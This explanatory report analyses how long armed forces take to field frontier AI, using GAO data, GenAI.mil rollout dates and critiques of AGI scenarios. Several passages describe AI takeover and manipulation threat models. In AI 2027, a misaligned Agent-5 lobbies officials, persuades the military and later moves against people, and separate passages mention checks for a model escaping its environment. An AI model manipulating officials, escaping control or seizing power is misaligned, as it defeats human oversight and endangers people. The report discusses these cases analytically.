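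These are large savings in drafting time, but they come from the Air Force's own account of two chosen examples, and engineers still have to review and finish every document. Cloys gives no figure for the review time or for the length of a whole test programme. If a programme needed a hundred documents and saved 18 hours on each, it would save 1,800 hours, or roughly one engineer's working year. Spread over ten engineers, that would shorten the schedule by four or five weeks, but only if everything else was waiting for the documents.

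An official at the agency that runs security clearances said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The AI makes many small decisions and passes the results up to a person. This is military approval work, but the agency approves people rather than systems, so faster clearances would shorten fielding only where a project was waiting for cleared staff.

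For software approvals, the evidence is mostly plans. In April 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, promised a fast-track process that would use AI tools to radically shorten approvals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In August 2026 Carroll still described the ATO as a major obstacle. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told an industry conference that approval can take as long as two years and that a pilot with AI agents might shorten it, but GovCIO Media reports no results from the pilot. *Army Pilots AI-Assisted Army MAX Platform to Accelerate Service Acquisitions* (Jamison, 2026) describes an AI-assisted platform that the Army is piloting to speed up its contracts for services.

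The Army's Project Gatekeeper comes closer to the loop in the model. It lets vendors test their code against Army security standards before they bid for a contract. The acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, wants companies to be able to log in, submit code and get approval within minutes. The system went live on 23 October 2026, and the Army planned to add frontier AI models later (Mitchell 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Four weeks later, the Army was still only planning to work with OpenAI on the project (Harper 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). Any time Gatekeeper saved in its first weeks therefore came from ordinary automation. A code check also covers only part of an ATO, which depends on the people, procedures and mission as well as the software.

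Ordinary automation alone can save a lot of time. Breaking Defense reports that a team supporting Marine Corps Community Services says it has cut the time for a traditional ATO package to less than 30 days, when approval often takes a year or more. The team credits automation in general. Carroll also points out that nearly all claims of very fast approval come from programmes that already have the right contacts, tools and earlier approvals. If a developer designs an application for a platform the government has already approved, the platform can automatically meet more than 80% of the security requirements. This is a form of bootstrapping, since software in use speeds up later software, but it depends on reusing approvals and would work even if AI never improved.

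Officials who use AI describe mixed results. In *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), an Army intelligence adviser praises AI for recognising targets but says that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". The Air Force's deputy chief information officer calls AI an aid to staff, not a replacement. If they are right, most of AI's speed-up of fielding work is still to come.

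Nobody has the data to test whether the loop works, so the lack of evidence does not show that it has failed. Carroll searched public and internal government records for figures on how long ATOs take and found no baseline for the whole process or any stage of it. People also measure from different starting points. Programme managers count from the contract award, authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete package, and contractors from when they receive clear requirements. A law for the 2026 fiscal year may produce better figures, because it requires the Pentagon to set timelines for ATOs, justify delays in writing and report to Congress twice a year.

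A fair test would compare offices that received the same AI tool at different times. It would measure approval time from the same starting event in each office and separate first approvals from renewals, which are much quicker. If approvals sped up in each office soon after the tool arrived, and not before, the tool would be the likely cause. If they sped up everywhere at once, a rule change or better AI at the contractors would be more likely.

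## What measured delays show

No official statistic covers the whole fielding delay, from when a capability exists at the frontier until units use it routinely. US figures for parts of it range from about eight weeks for an updated chatbot to more than twelve years for a major weapon. The reference case's six years falls between these two figures, which describe very different kinds of system.

### Weapons

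The Pentagon's major weapon programmes are now expected to take just over 12 years, on average, from start to first usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. First usable capability, which the Pentagon calls "initial operational capability", usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

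| Status of programme | Number | Average time from start to first capability |
|---|---|---|
| First capability reached | 43 | 132 months |
| Not yet reached, date set | 17 | 149 months (expected) |
| No date set, or date classified | 15 | Unknown |

The 60 programmes with dates average about 11.4 years, so the headline figure seems to describe the 17 that are still unfinished.

GAO's twelve years could be too long or too short as an estimate of L, because they cover a different period. GAO counts from the start of the programme, which may come before the technology works, so its figure can include development time that L leaves out. The Pentagon has a faster pathway for programmes that should finish within five years, and 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. But GAO leaves out any years when the technology existed and no one had started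 a programme to buy it. It also stops counting before L ends, since one squadron can be ready to fly a new aircraft while most of the air force waits for it. The F-15EX, an updated version of an old fighter, entered the faster pathway with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years, which suggests that development makes up much of the total for other weapons.

The average is rising. A year earlier, GAO had reported an increase of 18 months, to almost 12 years, and it expects a further increase because some programmes have delayed interim milestones without moving their delivery dates. At the recent pace reported by METR, the length of task that frontier AI can complete would have doubled about eight times between the 2024 and 2026 assessments. These averages show no sign that better AI was speeding up weapons procurement.

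Measured delays are weak evidence that AI will never shorten fielding. A weapon that reached its first units in 2026 after 11 years was started in about 2015, so most of the work on it came before AI could help. The set of programmes measured also changes from year to year. Changes to the schedules of unfinished programmes are more informative, because managers who expected AI to save them time could bring their dates forward. Among the 32 programmes that GAO examined most closely, two officially postponed first capability by more than a year, eight more delayed the tests or decisions that lead up to it, and six were still working out a new date.

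### The 30-day target for AI models

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a far shorter target for AI. Under the strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the Pentagon's AI office must agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that would allow the military to deploy each new model within 30 days of its public release. Vendors have to make that speed possible, and their ability to do so becomes a main criterion in future purchases. This is a little weaker than an order to adopt every frontier model within 30 days, which is how people often describe it. The 30 days also start at public release, which is later than the start of L.

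The best place to check the 30-day target is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using commercial AI on sensitive but unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Google released a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to commercial customers in February 2026. Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public-sector business, said GenAI.mil users got it "only eight weeks behind", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). That is nearly twice the target, but users had already had a preview version for several weeks. If a preview counts as deployment, the Pentagon may have come close to meeting the target.

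ChatGPT took much longer. When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI formally announced the addition of ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June, OpenAI expected it to debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived almost two months later, on 31 August. Grok arrived the same day, although a December deal had scheduled it for early 2026, according to the Lexington Institute's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*. Claude never arrived, because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use it.

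| Model on GenAI.mil | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial release, February 2026 | General access, late April 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| ChatGPT | Formal announcement, 9 February 2026 | Launch, 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| Grok | Deal announced, 24 December 2025 | Launch, 31 August 2026 | 250 days |
| Claude | Officials' promise, December 2025 | Never | None |

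Tucker describes some of the work behind the ChatGPT delay. OpenAI's product had to run in an environment separate from the commercial service, which the Defense Information Systems Agency builds. Building it involves finding the computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, and assembling the data the model will use. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Checking for ways the model could get out could take longer as models become more capable, since a better model might find more of them.

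The 203 days don't show how old the model was when it arrived. Neither the launch release from the Department of War nor Tucker's report names a version. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that other government users had access to OpenAI's latest models, the GPT-5.6 series, by 4 August. Military users were about four weeks behind them if the military version launched with the same models, and further behind if it launched with older ones.

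A force has to approve a new supplier only once, and the newly approved service can launch with a model that is only days old. After that, the delay for each new model is the time needed to update the service. At the recent pace METR measured, an update time of eight weeks puts users about 0.6 doublings behind the public frontier. A force with no approved supplier would fall 2.3 doublings behind in 203 days.

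The difference between eight weeks and seven months is probably mostly because Gemini 3.1 Pro was an update, while ChatGPT and Grok were new arrivals. Dahut, who has an obvious interest in saying so, also says that Google can get approval faster than its competitors because it serves government from its commercial cloud instead of building separate data centres. Neither explanation depends on how capable the models are.

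### Classified networks

Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil are for office work. The military used to rely on a single supplier of frontier AI, Anthropic, on the classified networks where it plans and runs operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir.

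By then the dispute with Anthropic was public. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Its work on Maven had moved months earlier.

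So the switch took six to seven months, even though the users, the data and most of the software were already in place. This is perhaps the best available figure for how long the Pentagon needs to fit a different model into systems it already depends on. It is about three times as long as the Gemini update took.

The episode also shows that a government can order a system withdrawn, which the fielding equation ignores by assuming that fielded capability, y, never falls. If a force's best model is at four doublings and its next best is at two, removing the best one immediately lowers y by two doublings, although neither the frontier nor the delay has changed. If the February order had taken effect at once, the most classified networks would have had no frontier model until at least May.

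Whether fielded capability fell in 2026 is less clear. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own department's decision, and the Pentagon has published no test comparing the models. But the replacements were newer, so he may be right.

The January strategy also set a deadline for more ambitious uses. It gave seven "pace-setting projects" six months to hold a first demonstration. These include AI agents for managing battles and a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI. Kane and Chaudhry say that the department missed this July deadline and has not reported the projects' status. GenAI.mil is one of the seven, so at least one project had something to demonstrate. Even a successful demonstration would be some way from routine use.

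### From access to routine use

GenAI.mil reached a million users within a month of opening, according to Dahut. It had almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and more than two million people used it in one week in September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon has about three million military and civilian staff, so by this measure it fielded a chatbot to most of its workforce in nine months.

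A user count doesn't show whether someone plans every convoy with AI or only asked it to shorten an email. It also doesn't show whether people wanted the tool. On launch day, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers, and at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

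Evidence about how AI affects the work itself is limited and mixed. The Pentagon told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers took six weeks, while a much larger staff normally takes six to nine months (Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026)). That is four to six times as fast, but it is a single example that the Pentagon chose to present.

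An anonymous US official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, a factor of 12. The official also said that GenAI.mil could not connect to their email or other software, and that they could not build agents with it. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with Nextgov/FCW's report in April that users had already built more than 100,000 agents on the platform, but possibly those agents could not reach the systems the official needed. If the time estimate is roughly right, the official's office had access to a frontier model but was missing most of its benefit.

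Access dates are easy to find because companies and governments announce them, but nobody announces when a brigade starts to depend on a tool. An analyst who uses the announced dates will therefore underestimate L, and may also conclude that L is falling when only the first stage is getting shorter.

Faster access could even delay routine use. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a 30-day target leaves too little time to find out how a model fails, and that operators will bypass a system they have learned not to trust. Suppose that after three months of testing, units would take another year to rely on a model. If the Pentagon cut the testing to one month, the announced delay would fall by two thirds. But if units then needed two years to trust the model, routine use would come after 25 months instead of 15.

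### Civilian technologies

Delays differ between settings in civilian AI too. The International AI Safety Report gives one to four years for coding assistants and a further three to five years for medical AI. These technologies date from roughly the same period, so age does not explain the difference.

The standard long-run study is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. It covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely between countries and between technologies.

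Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from growth in the use of each technology, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones. In their model, a technology arrives as a series of improving versions, and its use in a country rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A country that starts late follows the same curve, but at any given date it is on an earlier, steeper part. The bend in the curve therefore shows when the country started, after allowing for the growth of its economy. A country that uses little of the technology has a lower curve with the same bend, so the method can distinguish light use from a late start.

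The 45 years therefore run to the start of adoption, not to widespread use. The start of adoption is closer to access than to the end point of L.

Newer technologies spread sooner, with the average lag shrinking by about four years for each decade later they were invented. That is 0.4 years per year, well below the one year per year at which newer systems begin to overtake older ones.

### Why a trend over time is not an effect of capability

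This decline does not show that delay falls with capability, because it follows the date of invention, and much else changed over the same period. Transport and communications improved, countries traded more, and more people could read a manual. The technologies also differ in what countries need to adopt them. A country needs shipyards or foreign suppliers to adopt steamships, while it could run the early internet over telephone lines it already had. These factors could have shortened the delay even if later technologies were no more capable in the sense used for the x axis.

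The same problem arises with AI, and a little algebra shows how serious it is. Suppose that the delay depends on capability and also falls over time for other reasons, such as new laws or a greater fear of war:

L = a − bx − ct

Here b is the number of years that each doubling of capability saves, and c is the number of years that everything else saves per calendar year. In the reference case x = 2t, so

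L = a − (2b + c)t

An analyst who tracks the delay over time can estimate only the sum 2b + c. If the delay falls by six months a year, b could be 0.25 and c zero, or b zero and c 0.5. More years of the same data would not separate b from c, because capability and time rise together.

Both explanations fit the past, but they predict different future delays. Suppose the delay is six years and AI progress speeds up from two doublings a year to four. If capability was responsible for the earlier decline, the delay will now fall by one year each year, reaching three years after three years. If the other causes were responsible, it will keep falling by half a year each year and will be 4.5 years at that point.

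In the United States, the effects of better models and of orders from the top are particularly hard to separate in 2026, because both changed at the same time. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that when GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth told all staff to start using it at once and to make AI part of their daily work. The Navy ordered its commands to move to the platform by 30 April. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any rule not set by law. In June a presidential memorandum repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month. The Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, called the growth in users "organic" and said that his department does not prescribe how staff use AI. With orders like these in force, it is impossible to tell from the user numbers whether he is right.

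The Iran campaign began in the same months. War gives units a reason to use whatever is available and officials a reason to accept more risk. If the delay lengthens again in peacetime while models keep improving, that would be fairly good evidence that the war had shortened it.

### Slow systems that nobody has counted yet

An analyst can also find a falling delay when nothing has changed. Suppose four systems appear at the start of every year and always take one, three, five and seven years to field, so the true average stays at four years. At the start of 2027, the analyst collects every system that units already use and averages the delays by the year each system appeared.

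| Year systems appeared | Delays the analyst can see | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1, 3, 5 and 7 years | 4 years |
| 2021 | 1, 3 and 5 years | 3 years |
| 2023 | 1 and 3 years | 2 years |
| 2025 | 1 year | 1 year |

The delay seems to have fallen by three quarters in six years. If capability doubled twice a year over those years, an analyst might conclude that each doubling cuts the delay by about 11%, when the true effect is zero. The apparent fall arises because a system from 2025 can be in use by the start of 2027 only if it took two years or less to field.

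GenAI.mil shows on a small scale how an average of finished deployments can understate delay. In late April 2026 it added two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash (Salcedo 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken about eight weeks. By 1 May, Grok had been waiting 128 days and ChatGPT 81 days since their announcements, but that average would have excluded both. The same effect may explain part of the decline in lags that Comin and Hobijn found. Their data end in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 cannot show a lag of more than 20 years. The effect matters much less for nineteenth-century inventions, which had a century or more to reach even slow countries.

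GAO's figures at least include unfinished programmes, which are expected to take 17 months longer than the finished ones took. GAO calls the difference minimal, but it is in the direction the problem would produce, and counting the 15 programmes without a public date could make it larger.

Cancelled programmes distort the average further, because a programme that never delivers has no delay to record, so some of the worst cases drop out of the statistics. GAO reports that the Army spent more than seven years developing the M-10 Booker combat vehicle, and the Navy more than five years developing the Constellation-class frigate, before the programmes were cancelled. It also reports that the Air Force's acquisition chief has recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years. Claude's place on GenAI.mil is a similar case.

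The simplest remedy is to compare systems at the same age. In the example, a quarter of each year's systems are in use within two years of appearing.

### How to estimate L(x)

A proper estimate would need a list of systems that includes the ones still waiting and the ones that someone cancelled. For each, it would record the type of system, its capability, the date on which that capability first existed, and the date on which units came to use it routinely, if they have. The analyst could then model the chance that a waiting system enters use in a given month:

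chance = h₀ × e^(βx) × D × K

Here h₀ is the baseline monthly chance of arrival, which may vary with how long the system has waited. D is a factor for the calendar month and accounts for everything that affected all systems that month, including orders and wars. K is a factor for the kind of system. β is the effect of capability, estimated by comparing systems of the same kind that were waiting at the same time. A system that has not arrived still counts, because each month it waits is recorded as a month without arrival.

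If a system's monthly chance of being fielded stays constant while it waits, the average delay in months is one divided by that chance. A chance of 1 in 72 gives six years. If each doubling of capability raises the chance by 20%, a system twice as capable takes five years on average, and one four times as capable takes a little over four years. This simple version has no minimum delay, so an analyst would have to add one.

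The estimate of β includes only the time saved because newer systems are easier to field. If AI speeds up all fielding work at once, D absorbs that effect. Measuring it would require comparing offices that got AI tools at different times.

Either way, an analyst would need far more data than is now available. Suppose the analyst compares two groups of systems two doublings apart, and the true effect is 20% per doubling. The uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' chances is roughly √(1/n + 1/n), where n is the number of systems fielded in each group. For the effect to be twice the uncertainty, n has to be about 60. If the groups are four doublings apart, 15 in each would be enough. But four doublings take two years in the reference case, and armies seldom try to field a new model and a two-year-old one at the same time. GenAI.mil has so far provided only a handful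 of dates, and they measure different things.

The classified networks may offer a better way to estimate β. Seven new vendors got permission on the same day, under the same rules and during the same political push. If their models differ in capability, the time each takes to reach routine use would give some evidence about β that is not confounded by the calendar date. Seven is too few for a firm answer, and the vendors differ in experience and in how well they know the Pentagon. The January strategy orders monthly reports on how fast the pace-setting projects deploy their systems, so the government may be collecting some of the right data, but it has not published any.

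For now, a forecaster can choose the starting delay with more confidence than the slope. The published dates are compatible with delay falling steeply as AI becomes more capable, and with it not falling at all. If today's delays never changed, an update to an approved chatbot would bring the reference case's target to users about two months after the frontier reached it in year 5, while a new major weapon would bring it twelve years after, in year 17. GAO's measure of delay is only a rough substitute for L, but this difference of nearly twelve years is larger than the difference between any two forms of L(x) considered so far, which put the target between years 6 and 13.

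## What AGI scenarios assume about military fielding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive work as well as a person. Scenarios about its arrival rarely mention fielding delay, but many imply one by giving an AI system an earlier date than the weapons or decisions that depend on it. Measured delays vary so widely that scenario writers can choose among very different values.

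### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives the most detailed dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, in a race with China. The story has two endings. In the racing ending, OpenBrain keeps using a model that its own safety researchers distrust, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. The table lists the dates from that ending that are relevant to fielding.

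| Date in the story | Frontier AI | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1, a good but scatterbrained assistant | The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain, but bureaucracy and procurement slow integration |
| August 2027 | AI better than any human at AI research | The newest models are not yet in command networks |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Military leaders consult Agent-5 directly |
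| 2028 | Agent-5, now far beyond human geniuses in every field | Commanders speed up deployment, and factories make a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | No new milestone | The US and China both have drone swarms, new missiles and new interceptors |

In AI 2027, military leaders get advice from a new model almost immediately. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, and by December military leaders, cabinet officials and powerful members of Congress are talking to it, with separate copies on secure computers for classified material. In reality, the Pentagon took six to seven months in 2026 to replace Claude on its classified networks. A one-month delay is less far-fetched than that comparison suggests, because OpenBrain has held a Pentagon contract for about a year by then, and an approved supplier can update its models quickly. But advising leaders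 is different from routine use by military units, for which the scenario gives no date.

Weapons take longer. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building dangerous new weapons, and it promises weapons to counter them within a few months. (The scenario's wording could also mean that the few months apply to China's weapons.) Both countries have their new arsenals sometime in 2029. Counting from December 2027, the delay is between one and two years. If the designs needed the stronger AI of mid-2028, it could be as short as six months.

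In notes to the scenario, two of its five authors, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland, list five things Agent-5 might offer. Two are hardware. Perhaps a few thousand undersea drones would follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once, and small explosive drones, smuggled in by spies, would swarm data centres and bases. The other three are versions of Agent-5 for intelligence analysis, command and espionage. These are software, so they could arrive almost as fast as the advice.

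The story doesn't explain how anyone would test the undersea drones. Suppose an enemy has six missile submarines and a commander wants a 95% chance of destroying all of them. The drones then need a success rate of about 99% against each one. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. An AI could run the trials in simulation, but the commander would have to trust a simulator built by the same AI, as the story seems to assume commanders would.

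The story implies a threshold for the delay in fielding AI for advice. Procurement is as slow as usual in late 2026, and the newest models are still outside the command networks in August 2027, but four months later the delay has almost vanished. The delay for weapons looks more like bootstrapping, because Agent-5 is already advising the government when it argues for faster deployment. In the reference case, if the threshold were at or below ten doublings, units would have the target around year 5.1 with a remaining delay of one month, or in year 6 or 7 with a remaining delay of one to two years, as for the story's weapons.

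Hardware delays even the AI's own plans. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, at least two years after becoming superintelligent. It would first need to automate enough of the economy to survive without them.

### Persuasion, rivalry and special economic zones

Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives officials better advice than anyone else can, which removes some of the barriers to fielding. The AI Futures Project argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is doubtful for the weapons, at least, because lobbying can win a contract or a waiver but doesn't shorten the trials. Defence contractors already employ many good lobbyists, and major programmes are still slow.

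Rivalry accounts for more of the shorter delay in the story. China's AI gives the same advice in Beijing, and American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Fear of losing a war can shorten the delay even if the AI is no more capable, so readers can't tell from the story how much of the reduction comes from capability.

In the special economic zones, both governments waive red tape and let AI plan the new factories and laboratories. Many workers come for the high wages, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones would help with building permits and labour rules, but not with training a submarine crew or teaching a brigade to work with drones, both of which the story leaves out.

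Government orders remove some barriers earlier. In May 2027, OpenBrain's contract requires everyone who works on its models to get security clearances within two months, and most employees do so in time. In the scenario, the Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with the leading AI company only in late 2026, but the real Pentagon had already signed large contracts by mid-2025.

### Later updates

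The forecasts behind the scenario have changed several times, mainly on when capability arrives. The scenario uses 2027 because that was the single most likely year, but its authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035 when it came out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that three of the authors moved their median dates for superhuman coding AI later during 2025, and that two of them moved to earlier dates in early 2026. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again.

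The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which followed in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. If superintelligence did arrive in 2030 and the delays in *AI 2027* still applied, the new arsenals would appear in 2031 or 2032. The group's other updates since December 2025 deal with timelines, the speed of AI progress and regulation, and none is mainly about how long armed forces take to field AI.

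### What Willow Run supports

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander (2025), the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, explains the reasoning behind the scenario's fast factories. He starts with American industry in the Second World War. The US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and experience building and staffing factories.

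Alexander expects superintelligent AI to supply the talent and obtain the other resources it needs. Investors would rush to fund it. Governments would support it because a rival might be automating too, and an economy growing at 25% a year would soon fall far behind one growing at 50%. The AI companies could also buy existing factories. Alexander notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. On this argument, superintelligence might need one year to do what took officials in the 1940s three. Alexander is sceptical of this last step, but can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

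Ford's Willow Run factory built the B-24, a bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed and first flown in 1939. Willow Run shows how fast a country can mass-produce a weapon that already works. The drones in *AI 2027* first need new designs and trials. The three years Willow Run took to reach full output are also a poor measure of fielding time. The first bombers left the factory well before then, but each still needed a trained crew.

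Willow Run is also a famous success, and a less selective comparison gives a slower pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at surges in demand such as those during the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before the surge. A similar surge would double output every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for more established types.

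At those rates, output grows by a factor of 1.7 to 5.3 in a year. To reach a million robots a month at the end of 2028, factories would already need to be making at least 190,000 a month when superintelligence arrives. The notes to the story's other ending make this easier to imagine, because their total includes all the new kinds of robot, many of which are immobile factory machines.

The length of the wait depends on how much of the three years intelligence can shorten. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as in the war, though they are "very uncertain". Five times as fast would be about seven months, which is even quicker than Alexander's one year. But suppose that some of the time is fixed, because concrete has to set and heavy machines have to arrive:

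| Time that AI cannot shorten | Total if the rest goes five times as fast |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 2.2 years |

Epoch AI reports that building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Alexander's one year is therefore plausible for an existing factory, or perhaps for a new one built at the fastest Chinese pace. Building a new factory in the United States and meeting that timeline would require much faster construction as well as better management.

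Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite, with a "massive grain of salt", a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. The example suggests that poor management accounts for much of the normal delay on some projects, but a data centre houses finished products and, unlike some weapons, doesn't have to hit a moving target.

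### How fast factories could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how quickly AI might expand physical production. Davidson, whose worry about slow procurement appeared earlier, and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation. They call the paper a rough research note. It describes three stages of this expansion.

| Stage | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
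| AI-directed human labour | AI watches people work through phones and sensors, and tells them how to do it better | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots build factories that build more robots | The number of robots first doubles in about a year, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build almost anything that physics allows | Doublings in days or weeks |

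The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses. Individual workers would produce about twice as much, better-run firms would produce about three times as much, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. The product is 12, rounded down to 10.

They expect this industrial growth to start later than the growth in AI's cognitive abilities and to be slower at first. Cognitive tasks are easier to automate because there is more data on how people do them, they take place entirely on computers, and the important ones, such as AI research, cover a narrower range. AI algorithms currently become twice as efficient in a year or less, while robot technology probably takes one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

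The estimate of one year for the first robot doubling starts from the output of American factories. Each year they produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so they could replace themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast. The estimate assumes that factories that now make food or cars could make machine tools and robots instead.

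The other basis is the time a robot would take to earn back its own cost. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to one or two years because building the factories quickly is also expensive. They then lower it to a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They conclude in the appendix that the first doublings will probably take "a few years", which is longer than the year in the main text. Growing a drone industry eightfold takes three doublings, which would take three years at one year per doubling but nine at three years per doubling.

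Later doublings would be faster, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. After 18 doublings, or about 5.9 years, the number of robots doubles every six days. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, reaching the same pace would take 9.8 years.

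An army could wait years for large numbers of weapons even if it approved every design on the day it received it, because factories would first have to build up capacity. But existing factories could make the first few thousand drones with human workers, so the doubling time for robots hardly affects when the first military units get them.

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a country with twice its rival's GDP might gain a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. They also consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. If so, a rival that builds factories faster could field new weapons before the country with the best AI.

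### Claims of a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the strongest military claim in the later chapters of *Situational Awareness*, where he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. This is because he thinks superintelligence could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. He expects superintelligence by the end of the decade.

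The arithmetic is reasonable. At ten times the old pace, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress. But what counts in a war is the lead in fielded technology. The earlier formula for a challenger's lead needs one more term, for the head start:

fielded lead = k(A + L_rival − L_leader)

where k is again the speed-up in technology and A is the leader's head start at the frontier in years. If both forces take three years to field new technology, the delays cancel out and the leader still has its 20-year advantage, though it arrives three years later. If the leader takes three years and the rival takes one, the advantage is zero. Aschenbrenner expects militaries without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years, but he gives no separate estimate for fielding.

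The Gulf War doesn't provide one either. The US Air Force had flown stealth aircraft operationally since 1983, eight years before it used them over Baghdad. The war therefore shows the value of a lead in fielded technology, but not how quickly a country can gain that lead.

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, writes that AGI could take the tempo of military innovation from "decades to mere weeks". He spends most of the essay arguing that this won't happen by itself. He says human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step from the first idea to mass production, and that when AGI makes intelligence abundant, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and battlefield data.

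Going from 20 years to four weeks would be a 260-fold speed-up. If just one of those 20 years is spent on tests and production that AI can't shorten, the speed-up can't exceed 20-fold. Weeks could therefore be enough for new designs and perhaps new software, but hardly for a new aircraft. In this report's terms, Lavelle describes a delay that falls towards a floor, and he advises lowering that floor before AGI arrives by building factories that can switch quickly between designs, buying cheaper weapons with shorter lives, and linking every platform to data centres by satellite.

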